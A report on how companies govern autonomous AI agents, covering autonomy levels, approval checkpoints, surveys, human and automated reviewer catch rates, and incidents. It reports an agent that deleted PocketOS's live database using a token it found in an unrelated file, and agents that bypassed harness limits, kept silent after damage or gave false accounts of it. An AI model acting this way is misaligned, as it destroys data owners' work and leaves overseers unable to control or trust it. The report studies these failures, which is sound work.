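# Governing fully autonomous AI agents in companies: approval checkpoints, benchmarks and re-testing when models change

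## What it means for an AI agent to act without asking

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools that let it take actions, such as running code, changing records or sending messages. Unlike a chatbot that explains a shop's refund policy, an agent can pay the refund. Companies now let agents work in live systems with real customer records and money, and some of the agents' actions take effect without a person reviewing them first. Governing such an agent means deciding what it may do alone, what must wait for a person's approval, and what evidence supports the choice. The deployer, the company that uses the agent in its own operations, makes these decisions, usually about a model that another company built and can replace.

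There is no agreed definition of an AI agent. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), lists the features agents commonly share: they plan, make decisions and act with some independence, over several steps, towards a goal that a user sets.

Suppose an imaginary online retailer receives 1,000 refund requests a day. Its refund agent has four tools, which let it read orders, check a customer's identity, pay refunds and send email. Under the retailer's rules, the agent must check identity before it pays. It may refund only orders that arrived within the last 30 days, may never refund more than the customer spent, and may send money only to the card that paid for the order.

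### From instruction to payment

Suppose a customer writes that a €60 kettle arrived broken. The case then runs like this:

1. Software on the retailer's side bundles the retailer's instructions, a description of each tool and the customer's message into one text, the prompt, and sends it to the model.
2. The model returns a structured request: use the order-reading tool, with order number 4417.
3. The software runs that tool, adds the order record to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back.
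4. The model requests the identity check, then a refund of €60, then an email. After each request the software runs the tool and returns the result.
5. The model returns a closing message with no tool request in it, and the loop ends.

The model produces only text, and the retailer's software moves the money by acting on that text. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers building on its Claude models, states that the model "never runs anything on its own". The model receives a tool's description and results, but not its code. If the payment tool paid twice but reported one success, the prompt would contain no sign of the second payment.

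The software can therefore hold the payment the model has requested until a person or an automated reviewer allows it. This stop is called an approval checkpoint. Some tools do not allow one, because Anthropic runs web search and a few other tools on its own servers, and these have usually finished before the deployer's software receives a response.

The harness is the software around the model that supplies its instructions, tools, memory and permissions. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Bolin (2026) uses the word for the program that runs the agent loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and notes that a single turn could involve hundreds of tool calls. He also notes that the Codex sandbox, which limits what a command can access, covers only Codex's own command-line tool. This matters to anyone who relies on a harness for safety, because tools from other sources have to enforce their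 own limits.

*Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026), a review of how developers build agents, treats the degree of autonomy as a setting of the harness, the software around the model. An operator can adjust this setting for each task, tool and company policy. Two retailers can therefore use the same model, with one agent paying refunds and the other only drafting them.

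### Who sees what

Up to three companies supply and run the refund agent: the provider makes and hosts the model, an agent vendor sells the harness, and the retailer is the deployer. Sometimes one company fills two roles. For example, OpenAI makes both the model and the harness of its ChatGPT Agent, and a retailer with enough engineers can write its own harness.

The provider can change the model and log every prompt that reaches its servers. On OpenAI's service, it also writes the system message, the highest-priority part of the prompt, while the customer's software supplies the tool descriptions and other instructions. The provider cannot see into the harness or the retailer's payment ledger. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026), a proposal for tracing agents to their owners, assumes this split and describes it as the usual case.

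The vendor can change the loop, the default permissions and sometimes the model. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 30 widely used agents, describes HubSpot's Breeze, a product for building business agents. The platform picks the model automatically, while the customer fills in templates and decides which actions need approval. Neither the vendor nor the customer fully controls or sees what the other contributes.

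The deployer therefore sees the consequences most clearly but knows least about their causes. The retailer knows its customers, its rules and where the money went, but it cannot inspect the model. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, conclude that no single company in such a chain has a complete picture, for three reasons. Firms keep what they know about risks confidential, they may not know that they have created a risk, and some risks appear only in use because they come from a combination of parts. Suppose the refund agent's payment tool treats a blank amount as "refund the whole order", and its model leaves the amount blank whenever the customer names none. Each part might pass its own maker's tests, but together they would refund a €400 order because of one broken cup.

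Developers publish little about the safety testing of their agents. Staufer and colleagues found no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents they examined and no information on outside testing for 23. They looked only at public material and what developers told them, so a large customer may get more information under contract. But even a fully open provider could not disclose every risk because, according to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), model providers cannot fully anticipate risks that arise only with particular tools in a particular setting.

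The EU's AI Act also uses "provider" for a company that develops an AI system, so the term can refer to the agent vendor. *Regulating AI Agents* distinguishes the Act's model providers, system providers and deployers, which match the refund agent's three companies fairly well.

### Five levels of autonomy

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) sorts agents by the role left to the user, meaning whoever makes the initial request. That definition fits a researcher with an assistant better than it fits a refund desk, where the customer makes the request but should not approve the payment. For a refund agent, the relevant role is the one left to the retailer's employee.

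| Level | Employee's role | The refund agent at this level | What the employee can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Finds an order or drafts an email when the employee calls on it | Runs the whole case |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the steps of a case with the employee | Takes over any step at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Works the case and consults the employee on doubtful claims | Gives feedback, pauses the work, requests changes |
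| 4 | Approver | Works alone, but stops when it is stuck or when a refund exceeds, say, €200 | Approves or refuses |
| 5 | Observer | Pays and writes to the customer without stopping | Reads the log, or shuts the agent off |

"Fully autonomous" means level 5. Under Feng and colleagues' strict definition, the user has only an activity log and an emergency off-switch, and the agent keeps trying or finds a way round when it runs into an obstacle. Reed and colleagues use a looser test, that the AI makes decisions and puts them into effect without human approval. Under both definitions, nobody approves the action before it happens, which is what matters to a deployer. Because autonomy is a harness setting, the retailer can mix levels, using level 5 for a €20 refund and level 4 for a €500 one.

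An agent's level of autonomy is separate from how capable it is and how much it can reach. A very capable agent can be at level 1 if its developers make it wait for instructions. IMDA also distinguishes autonomy from "action-space", the range of actions that an agent's tools and permissions allow. A level 4 agent with free use of the payment system can lose the retailer a lot of money through one careless approval, while a level 5 agent that can only read orders cannot lose any directly.

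The five-role scheme works less well as a questionnaire than as a design vocabulary. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a survey of software developers who use coding agents, tried the five roles in a pilot. Participants found them so slow and difficult to interpret that the survey switched to a plain five-point scale.

Sources disagree on whether any level 5 agents are in use yet. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions, repeats an earlier paper's claim that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. Staufer and colleagues place six business platforms at levels 3 to 5 once a customer has deployed an agent on them, because an incoming email or a database change triggers the agent and it then works without human involvement. The disagreement is partly about definitions, since an agent can be fully autonomous in one narrow workflow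 and nowhere else. The index also rated the most capable version of each product that a customer could readily configure, using documentation rather than experiments. It is therefore good evidence that companies can buy level 5 agents, but weaker evidence of how many use them.

Feng and colleagues suspect that the risks of level 5 outweigh the benefits in most cases. They see a justification for it where human involvement demonstrably makes results worse, or where the agent works in a closed environment and cannot affect the outside world. Refunds do affect the outside world, so the retailer would need evidence that human involvement makes results worse.

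### Why ordinary software controls fit badly

An engineer can read the code of a conventional refund program and list every call it will ever make to the payment system. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (Oswal and Cadeddu, 2026) points out that no such list exists for an agent, because the model chooses each action and its details while the task is running. A network rule that lets the agent reach the payment system does not determine which payments it may make. Oswal and Cadeddu work for a company that builds controls for AI agents, and they report no measured results, but this point follows from how network rules work and does not depend on measurements.

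Some traditional controls still work. The retailer can build a rule into the payment tool that no refund may exceed the price of the order, so the model cannot break it. Sequences of actions are harder to control. The agent is allowed to read Anna's order and to email Ben, but emailing the contents of her order to Ben is a data breach. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) makes the general point that the violations companies care about are properties of a series of actions, while access controls rarely take earlier actions into account.

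An agent can also act differently when it gets the same request again. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran six models on 19 office tasks, ten times each, for 1,140 runs. The simulated tools always gave the same output for the same input, so any variation came from the models. One score measured how closely the order of tool calls matched between runs. It divided the number of edits needed to turn one sequence into the other by the length of the longer sequence, then subtracted the result from one. If one run of the refund agent reads the order, checks identity, pays and emails, and another skips the identity check, the two runs differ by one edit in four steps and score 0.75. The average across the study was 0.87. A second score compared the details passed to each tool, as the share of matching entries among all distinct entries, and averaged 0.69. That average fell to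 0.52 when requests were vague, as customers' requests can be.

Differences in the order of tools were associated with failure. When the sequence score was 0.90 or higher, 90.2% of runs were correct, compared with 61.2% below that. Differences in the details showed no significant link with failure, and Yagubyan calls them benign. That may not apply to a retailer's refund agent, because the harmless differences were things like search phrases and date formats, while the refund agent's details include the amount. If a payment request contains an order number, an amount and a reason, two runs that differ only in the wording of the reason share two of four distinct entries and score 0.5, the same as two runs that differ only in the amount.

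The models in that study, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, are old, and newer ones may well be more consistent. They also ran at a common default setting that includes some randomness in word choice. Turning the randomness off does not fully solve the problem, according to *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026), because changes in tool outputs, numerical rounding and hardware differences can still make two runs diverge.

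### The governance gap

The governance gap is the difference between the authority an agent holds and the deployer's ability to check how the agent uses it. The gap can be wide even when the agent is accurate. If the refund agent handles 995 of the day's 1,000 requests correctly but the retailer cannot find the other five, the retailer can neither correct them nor show that there were only five. *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (2026) argues that what an institution can verify limits how much authority it can defensibly hand over. For instance, a bank that cannot trust a model's explanations of its money-laundering alerts can require a person's approval before an alert is closed.

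The gap can widen without anyone deciding that it should. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes "authority creep" in financial firms, where staff gradually relax confirmations and raise thresholds until a powerful system is running under rules written for a cautious pilot. The retailer's limit for unapproved refunds might rise this way from €20 to €50 to €200, with no new test at any step. Meanwhile, employees who no longer review cases lose the skill to do so.

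One of the gap's three parts is approval that does not catch harm. A checkpoint helps only if the reviewer notices the bad request. Wu and colleagues found that even among developers who review an agent's code carefully, 61% often approved some kinds of agent action without a close look.

Another problem is tests that do not predict how an agent will behave at work. A model's published scores come from tests with different tools, instructions and levels of autonomy from those it will have in the company. Staufer and colleagues warn that buyers who rely only on documents about the model risk false assurance. The retailer cannot learn from such documents whether the agent will check identity before paying when an angry customer insists that there is no time.

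The last is evidence that expires when the model changes. Feng and colleagues propose certificates that state the highest level at which an agent may operate. These would lapse whenever a change to the model, prompts, tools or surroundings could alter the agent's behavior. By the same logic, if the refund agent passes 500 test cases in March and the provider replaces the model in June, the results apply only to the March agent. Feng and colleagues would allow quicker renewal after minor updates, but the retailer would struggle to judge which updates are minor because it cannot inspect the model.

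## Why companies struggle to hand over control

In early 2026, people still took part in most of what AI agents did at work, and few of the agents' actions were irreversible. The largest dataset on this comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from thousands of customers and about 500,000 sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In those sessions, Anthropic could follow a piece of work from start to finish.

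### How much freedom agents get

To protect customers' privacy, Anthropic's researchers had the Claude model label the calls instead of reading the records themselves. Based on these labels, 80% of calls came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. A person appeared to be involved in 73% of calls, and 0.8% of calls appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

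These averages are a poor guide to a refund desk. The imaginary retailer's agent typically makes four calls per case, and at least one of them, the email, is irreversible. That rate is about 30 times the average. The average is so low partly because software engineering accounted for nearly half of all calls, while customer service, finance and e-commerce each made up a few percent at most. Sampling by call also gives more weight to long tasks, so a coding job with 200 calls counts 50 times as much as a refund with four.

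The true share of calls with a person involved is probably below 73%. In a manual check, Claude was nearly always right when it found no person involved, but it sometimes found one where there was none. A customer's message, for instance, can look like human direction when the agent is only sorting it. But some of Anthropic's customers may have staff review the agent's work later, which Anthropic cannot see. Anthropic also could not tell real actions from tests, and it believes many of the riskiest calls were security exercises.

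Humans were involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, but 67% on complex ones such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical when there are many, and that experienced users, who give agents more freedom, may also bring harder tasks.

Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work before the agent stops), compared with 5% for newcomers. Anthropic interprets this as people moving from approving each action to watching and stepping in when necessary.

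That is plausible, but the data also fit other explanations. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks that need more correction, and newcomers may look cautious because Claude Code asks for approval by default. A count of interruptions also doesn't show whether they came in time. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by cases where the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). None of the five most common reasons is clearly about stopping a harmful action.

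Users also need a product that lets them watch and interrupt the agent. Staufer and colleagues found that browser agents, which operate websites for a user, mostly ran at levels 4 and 5 of the autonomy scale. Two of them, Browser Use's agent and Perplexity's Comet, gave the user no way to step in during a task. Only five of the 30 agents in their index had a "watch mode" for following critical actions live.

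### What companies report in surveys

Surveys cover more companies than traffic data from one provider, but they record what people believe about their own firms. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports two surveys by the technology news site VentureBeat. VentureBeat asked whether a firm lets some changes to its live systems go through on automated test results alone, without human review, or is building towards that within a year. Among firms that deploy autonomous agents, 75% said yes in July 2026 and 56% in August. The August figure combines 32% that already allow it for specific low-risk agents or changes and 24% that are working on it. The share expecting to keep human approval rose from 20% to 42%.

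Companies may be cautious partly because their tests have let failures through. Of the August respondents whose firms test before release, 61% had seen at least one agent or AI feature pass the tests and then fail in front of customers within the past year. Fairly good tests could still produce that figure, because it is the share of respondents who saw at least one failure, not the share of releases that failed. If the retailer releases 20 changes to its agents in a year, and each has a 5% chance of passing the tests and then failing a customer, the chance of at least one such failure is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

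The fall from 75% to 56% is weak evidence of a change across the market. VentureBeat's readers and panel members chose whether to answer, and the July and August groups were separate. Only 140 people answered in August, and about 118 of them worked at firms with autonomous agents. A larger share had the final say over AI purchases than in July (53% compared with 44%). That difference does not explain the fall, because the figure among these buyers also dropped, from 88% to 61%.

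However, reported use of OpenAI's own testing tools rose from 31% to 59% in the same month. Few products gain customers that fast, so VentureBeat may have reached a different mix of companies in August. Plumb notes that the rise in firms keeping human approval was statistically significant, but a significance test accounts only for chance variation, not for differences in who decided to take part.

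A much larger survey suggests that unsupervised AI is already common. *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the research firm Vanson Bourne's survey of 3,600 decision-makers at companies with revenue above $500 million. For each of five kinds of AI, 54% to 59% said their team's systems could act within set rules without routine review or finish whole processes without human approval. Yet 87% wanted a better way to approve, monitor and control AI. Among companies that had deployed or expanded AI quickly, 25% reported losing visibility or control, or losing track of agents' permissions.

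The Vanson Bourne figures are higher than VentureBeat's 32% largely because the question was broader. It covered five kinds of AI, including predictive analytics and robotic process automation (software that repeats fixed office steps). A program that copies invoice numbers between two systems every night would count as acting without review, but it is not an agent that chooses its own actions. The "more than half" figure therefore cannot be used as the share of companies with fully autonomous agents.

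The accounting and consulting firm EY (2026) surveyed senior AI executives and similarly concluded in September that companies are deploying autonomous systems faster than their processes and controls can keep up. EY sells risk consulting, so it benefits when executives worry about oversight. VentureBeat's surveys are its own research product. Pogorelec names no sponsor for the Vanson Bourne survey, but the only executive quoted heads Avanade, a technology consultancy. These interests may have influenced the choice of questions and headline results, though they do not make the answers false.

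None of these surveys can show how often agents cause harm. A manager may not know what an agent did, and a firm with good monitoring may report more failures than one that doesn't check. Respondents can also easily agree that their controls need improvement. Single incidents give more detail about which control was missing, but little evidence of how common the problem is.

### The PocketOS database deletion

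On April 24, 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software that car rental firms use for bookings, payments and vehicle tracking. Press coverage sometimes names Cursor and sometimes Claude, because Cursor made the agent's harness and Anthropic made its model, Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS deployed the agent and rented servers and storage from Railway.

Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* gives the founder's account. The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a separate copy of the system for testing changes, when a login credential did not match. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume. It then found an access token, a string of characters that works like a password, in a file unrelated to the task. It used the token to send Railway one request, and the deletion took nine seconds.

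| What happened | What was missing | Who could have supplied it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent chose deletion as a fix, though nobody had asked for it | A checkpoint that holds every deletion for a person | PocketOS, Cursor |
| It found a token in an unrelated file | Storage for tokens that the agent cannot read | PocketOS |
| A token made for managing web domains could also delete databases | A token limited to one task or project | PocketOS, Railway |
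| Railway deleted the volume at once | A confirmation step or a delay | Railway |
| The backups appeared to vanish with the volume | A separate backup that PocketOS could restore itself | PocketOS, Railway |

Crane and Railway disagree about the token. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be limited by operation, environment or resource, so each one gave access to everything. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab's article for Railway, lists tokens that cover a whole account, one workspace or one project. PocketOS's token covered the whole account. Railway has a reputation to protect, but customers can check which tokens it offers, so its list is probably right. Abdelwahab also concedes that Railway's process for creating a token did not make the right choice obvious. Both sides agree that the token could do far more than its task required, which is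 the point that matters for governance.

Railway gave anyone who deleted a volume through its website 48 hours to undo it, but the agent bypassed this protection because deletions sent directly by software took effect immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to those deletions. A deployer can look for this weakness in its own systems. For example, the retailer's staff website might ask for confirmation above €500 while the payment service behind it accepts any amount from a program.

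Written rules did not stop the deletion either. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent listed rules it had broken, which Crane presents as a confession. The list is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a model writes such an explanation afterwards and can produce a plausible one without any record of the cause. The rule it quoted also banned destructive commands in git, a tool for tracking versions of code, but the agent had deleted the volume another way. Crane's broader conclusion is still right that instructions in a prompt are advice and that the systems receiving the agent's requests have to enforce the rules.

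A checkpoint alone might not have prevented the deletion. The request identified the volume by a string of letters and digits and did not show that it held live customer data. A reviewer who believed the agent was working in staging could easily have approved it.

When Crane wrote the account, he believed that the newest usable backup was three months old. Rental firms had customers arriving on Saturday morning and no record of their bookings, which Crane helped them rebuild from payment histories, calendars and emails. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that Railway later recovered the data, as both companies confirmed. According to Abdelwahab, Railway keeps off-site copies for disasters, and the deletion had only made the customer's backups look unavailable. The lasting damage was much smaller than the first reports suggested,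 but for more than 30 hours PocketOS did not know whether it would get the data back and had no way to restore it itself.

### The Swedish television season

There is only poor evidence that an AI agent caused an apparently similar failure reported in October 2026. The newspaper *Aftonbladet* cited unnamed sources who said that the production company Mastiff had given an AI agent access to a server, where it deleted a finished season of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige*. *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026) reported on October 14 that the broadcaster, TV4, confirmed a "technical breakdown" but knew nothing about AI involvement.

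TV4's program director, Mia Lindqvist, then said that no AI agent had acted independently and blamed human error and a failed backup. Landymore (2026) noted in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* that this wording did not rule out AI altogether, since a person might have made the error while using an AI tool. Five days later the denial was broader, with Priestley (2026) reporting in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* that TV4's investigation had found human error and no AI involvement.

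TV4 has an interest in how the story looks, but an investigation it publicly endorses is better evidence than unnamed sources. The incident should not count as a case of an agent destroying data. It is still useful for planning because the backup failed in every version of the story. The editors therefore had to recut the season from raw footage, and TV4 moved the premiere to 2027. A backup that nobody has tried to restore gives little assurance, whether a person or an agent deletes the original.

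The dispute also shows why an agent needs its own login. If the refund agent shares an employee's account, the retailer's records will show the same name whichever of them made a payment. With separate accounts, the retailer could check within minutes which one made it.

### Causes in 290 reports of damaged files

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of AI agents misusing access to files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 described a weakness without demonstrated harm. The researchers labeled 100 reports by hand, then had an agent label all 290 and reviewed its labels.

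They sorted the causes by whether they involved the model, the harness or the user who reviews the agent's requests. One report can have several causes, so the counts add up to more than 290.

| Where the cause lay | Reports | Share of 290 | Most frequent problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness | 218 | 75% | Guardrails that failed (147), rigid access rules (130) |
| Model | 168 | 58% | Wrong action (130), instructions not followed (56), hidden instructions from an attacker (21) |
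| User review | 105 | 36% | Automatic approval (80), requests that did not reveal the effect (31) |

On average, each report involved 1.7 of the three. In one typical combination, the model chooses a harmful command, the harness fails to recognize it, and the user has turned approval off. Many harnesses block commands by their wording, which leaves gaps because different commands can have the same effect. In 77 reports, the agent got around a limit on the harness's own file tools by using the general command line. Overly strict rules also caused harm because people removed them. One user switched off delete protection so an agent could clear up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

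A better model would not fix all of this. In 28 reports, the user's instruction was no longer in the prompt because the harness had shortened a long session to save space. The refund agent could lose its rule about checking identity the same way during a long exchange with a customer, but a check inside the payment tool would still apply.

Agents rarely alerted anyone when something went wrong. In reports that described the agent's reaction, 68% of agents carried on as if nothing had happened, and another 11% gave a false account of events. Of the reports that covered recovery, 40% involved permanent loss of some or all of the data.

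The study cannot show how risky agents are, because nobody knows how many sessions ended without trouble. People are also more likely to post about a wiped drive than about a small error they quickly repaired. Claude Code appears in 97 reports and Codex in 61, but without usage figures we cannot conclude that Claude Code is more dangerous. Most cases involve individual programmers' computers, where access is often looser than a company would allow on its payment system.

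Zhong and colleagues have a stake in this diagnosis because they also built a remedy, a file system called YoloFS. It holds an agent's changes in a separate area until the user accepts them. In tests on 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight, and the user could still reject the changes in the other three. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before while asking the user fewer questions. This suggests a company can sometimes give an agent more freedom by making its actions reversible. The approach suits files, which a computer can copy, better than refunds, which a retailer no longer controls once they are paid.

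### Too little freedom or too much

Anthropic argues that people give agents less freedom than the models can handle, and calls the difference a "deployment overhang". Part of its evidence is how long Claude Code works without stopping. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. The growth was steady and didn't jump with each new model, which suggests that the models' ability was not the only limit. Among Anthropic's own staff, success on the hardest tasks doubled from August to December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

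Anthropic also cites an estimate by METR, an organization that tests AI models, that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete, with a 50% success rate, tasks that take a person nearly five hours. But mistakes in that setting had no real consequences, and a retailer would not let a refund agent work unsupervised if it got only half of the difficult cases right. Anthropic warns that METR's figure and its own are not directly comparable, because METR's is the time a person would need, not the time the model runs.

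The evidence from Anthropic's staff is stronger, but it comes from skilled users doing programming. Software is unusually easy to check because a programmer can run it before release. Anthropic acknowledges that an agent's work in law, medicine or finance may take much more effort to check, which could make trust grow more slowly there. Anthropic also sells the models, so it benefits when customers use agents more.

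The opposing view is that companies have connected agents to live systems before they can check or contain them. Crane says this of the whole industry, and the EY and Vanson Bourne surveys support it. The incidents do too, since one misplaced token was enough to expose PocketOS's entire database. But this evidence overrepresents failures as much as Anthropic's overrepresents successes, because few people publish reports about agents that run without incident. Neither side has the number of harmful actions per thousand at each level of autonomy in the same kind of work, which would settle the question.

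The two views are partly compatible, because Anthropic is describing what models can do and its critics are describing what companies can verify and undo. A company can also control agents too tightly in some places and too loosely in others. The retailer might require an employee to approve every €15 refund, yet leave a key that can change the retailer's bank details in a shared file. It would do better to relax the refund rule and remove the key.

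Anthropic opposes rules that would require a person to approve every agent action, arguing that they add friction without necessarily making agents safer. Many companies are nevertheless investing in human review. When VentureBeat asked in August which reliability investment would grow most over the next year, 30% chose human review workflows, more than any other option. Whether these workflows make agents safer depends on how often reviewers refuse the harmful requests they see.

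## How often reviewers catch a harmful action

In a controlled experiment with 1,053 paid testers, people refused about one in seven dangerous requests, while an automated reviewer blocked almost nine in ten. Anthropic reported the result in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026), which announced that new Claude Code sessions on most plans would default to auto mode, where a separate model reviews actions and users are no longer asked to approve each one.

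### One dangerous prompt per session

A research vendor recruited the testers for a coding study and had them work in a practice environment, not on their own projects. They knew the vendor was evaluating them but not which behavior it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approval did no damage because only the displayed text had changed. Anthropic compared the testers' decisions with auto mode's on the same commands.

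| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 (86.4%) |
| Total | 937 (89%) | 116 (11%) | 1,053 |

Anthropic published the 800, the 6 and the totals for refusals and blocks. The other figures come from subtraction. With this many testers, the 13.6% has a margin of sampling error of only about two percentage points.

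A person clicking through prompts would have been a poor second check behind the automated reviewer. Testers refused only 5% of the commands that auto mode allowed. Together, the testers and auto mode would have stopped 943 commands, six more than auto mode alone.

Testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% once they had seen 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue, the loss of attention that comes from answering many mostly harmless requests, could explain the drop. But part of the drop may occur because testers who click quickly from the start are more likely to reach a fiftieth prompt.

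In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. That rate alone doesn't show that they review carelessly, because if one prompt in 1,000 were harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%. Anthropic therefore compares it with how users respond to plans, the outlines Claude presents before it starts work, which they reject 39% of the time. Users do push back on some requests, but they can also reject a plan over taste or approach, so someone who read everything carefully might still reject far more plans than commands.

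According to Anthropic, 62% of users had at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), based on 18 interviews and a survey of 115 software practitioners, warns against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because they may only reflect fatigue.

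### Whether people do better elsewhere

There are good reasons to distrust the 13.6% figure. Anthropic sells Claude Code and used the figure to justify a change it was announcing. It also did not report how many harmless commands the testers or auto mode refused in the study, which matters because a reviewer that refused everything would catch every dangerous command. The testers were paid to finish an exercise and had nothing of their own at stake, so they might have read less carefully than a developer whose own database was at risk.

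Three outside studies measured much higher catch rates. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, described in plain language. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task, for example by reading private messages. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of which broke the user's instructions. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) reports results from a browser game about approving a coding agent's commands.

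| Study | Who reviewed | Harmful share of requests | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | One per session | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues | 20 volunteers with a conventional prompt | 50% | 45% |
| Yan | 34 people approving every action | 39% | 59.6% |
| Wauters | Players in over 40,000 games | About 34% | About 66% |

These people had nothing at stake either, so low stakes cannot be the main reason Anthropic's testers did so badly. A likelier reason is that the testers met one dangerous request among many harmless ones and were not looking for it. Wauters's players knew threats were coming and missed only 11.7% of the obviously destructive commands, while Anthropic's testers approved 86% of the commands that Anthropic considered clearly dangerous. The two studies used different commands, but the gap is very large. Harmful requests are rare in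 real work, as they were in Anthropic's experiment, so its conditions were the more realistic in this respect.

What reviewers see matters too. In Hossain and colleagues' study, refusals rose to 76% with the interface that explained most about an action's consequences.

Alert reviewers also refuse a lot of harmless work. Players in Wauters's game blocked a routine command for clearing old build files 45% of the time. Only about one player in five caught every threat while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands. Players missed more threats towards the end of each game, which is consistent with approval fatigue, though they were also running out of time.

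Yan also tested whether people do better when a model handles the easy decisions. The model passed ten of the 18 actions to a person, including all seven that went too far. People still approved 46% of those seven, compared with 40% among people who reviewed everything, but the groups were too small to rule out chance as the reason for the difference. Some of the overreach was mild, and a few of the "misses" were probably things that people were happy to have done. In the group that reviewed everything, 88% let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, while 21% let it announce publicly that the user was traveling.

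The retailer's forecast depends heavily on which study it uses. Suppose an employee must approve all 1,000 refunds in a day, and five are wrong. The employee would stop fewer than one on average at Anthropic's rate, and about three at Yan's. The retailer cannot know in advance which rate applies to its staff, but it could find out by occasionally planting a wrong refund that the payment system will not execute.

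A company should not ask the employees who review an agent's actions to estimate how often they catch harmful ones. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people programmed with an agent that sometimes produced hidden defects, and they were often highly confident when they missed them.

### What 203 developers say they approve unread

Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers about seven kinds of agent action, including running destructive commands and changing live systems. Of the 105 careful code reviewers, 64 (61%) often approved at least one kind of action without a close look. The share among the other developers was 67%, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

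A threshold of one kind of action out of seven is easy to meet. For individual kinds, the share who often approved without close review ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. Still, careful code review does not make up for careless approval, because an agent can delete data or leak a password without leaving a trace in the code it delivers.

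Among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of other developers. Heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more requests, but a gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported more approval without close review than other developers for six of the seven kinds of action.

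These are volunteers' reports about their own habits. Wu and colleagues discarded 380 of 583 submissions, most of them because they were completed too quickly, so the remaining sample may over-represent conscientious people. The survey also cannot show how many of the unread requests were harmful.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also looked for harm in real work from May and June 2026. A model graded sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, from customers who allow this use of their data. It scored the severity of any harm from 0 to 10 and rated how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm counted as serious from 7, the level of deleting rows from a live database. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

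This comparison is weaker than the experiment because it covers only flagged sessions. Suppose there were 10,000 sessions in each mode, and the safety systems flagged 100 of the manual ones and 300 of those in auto mode. At the same percentages, about six manual sessions and seven auto mode sessions would be seriously harmful, so auto mode would be slightly worse overall. Anthropic did not publish the numbers needed to rule this out.

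Users also mostly chose their own mode, and Anthropic had advised them to keep reviewing high-stakes work themselves. Mistakes in such work are more likely to be serious, so the manual sessions may have looked worse because they contained riskier tasks. The model's grading could also be wrong, but its errors would produce the gap only if they differed between the two modes.

### How an automated reviewer decides

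Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which accompanied the launch in March 2026, describes the process. In outline:

1. The harness allows some actions without review. These include reading files and editing files inside the project.
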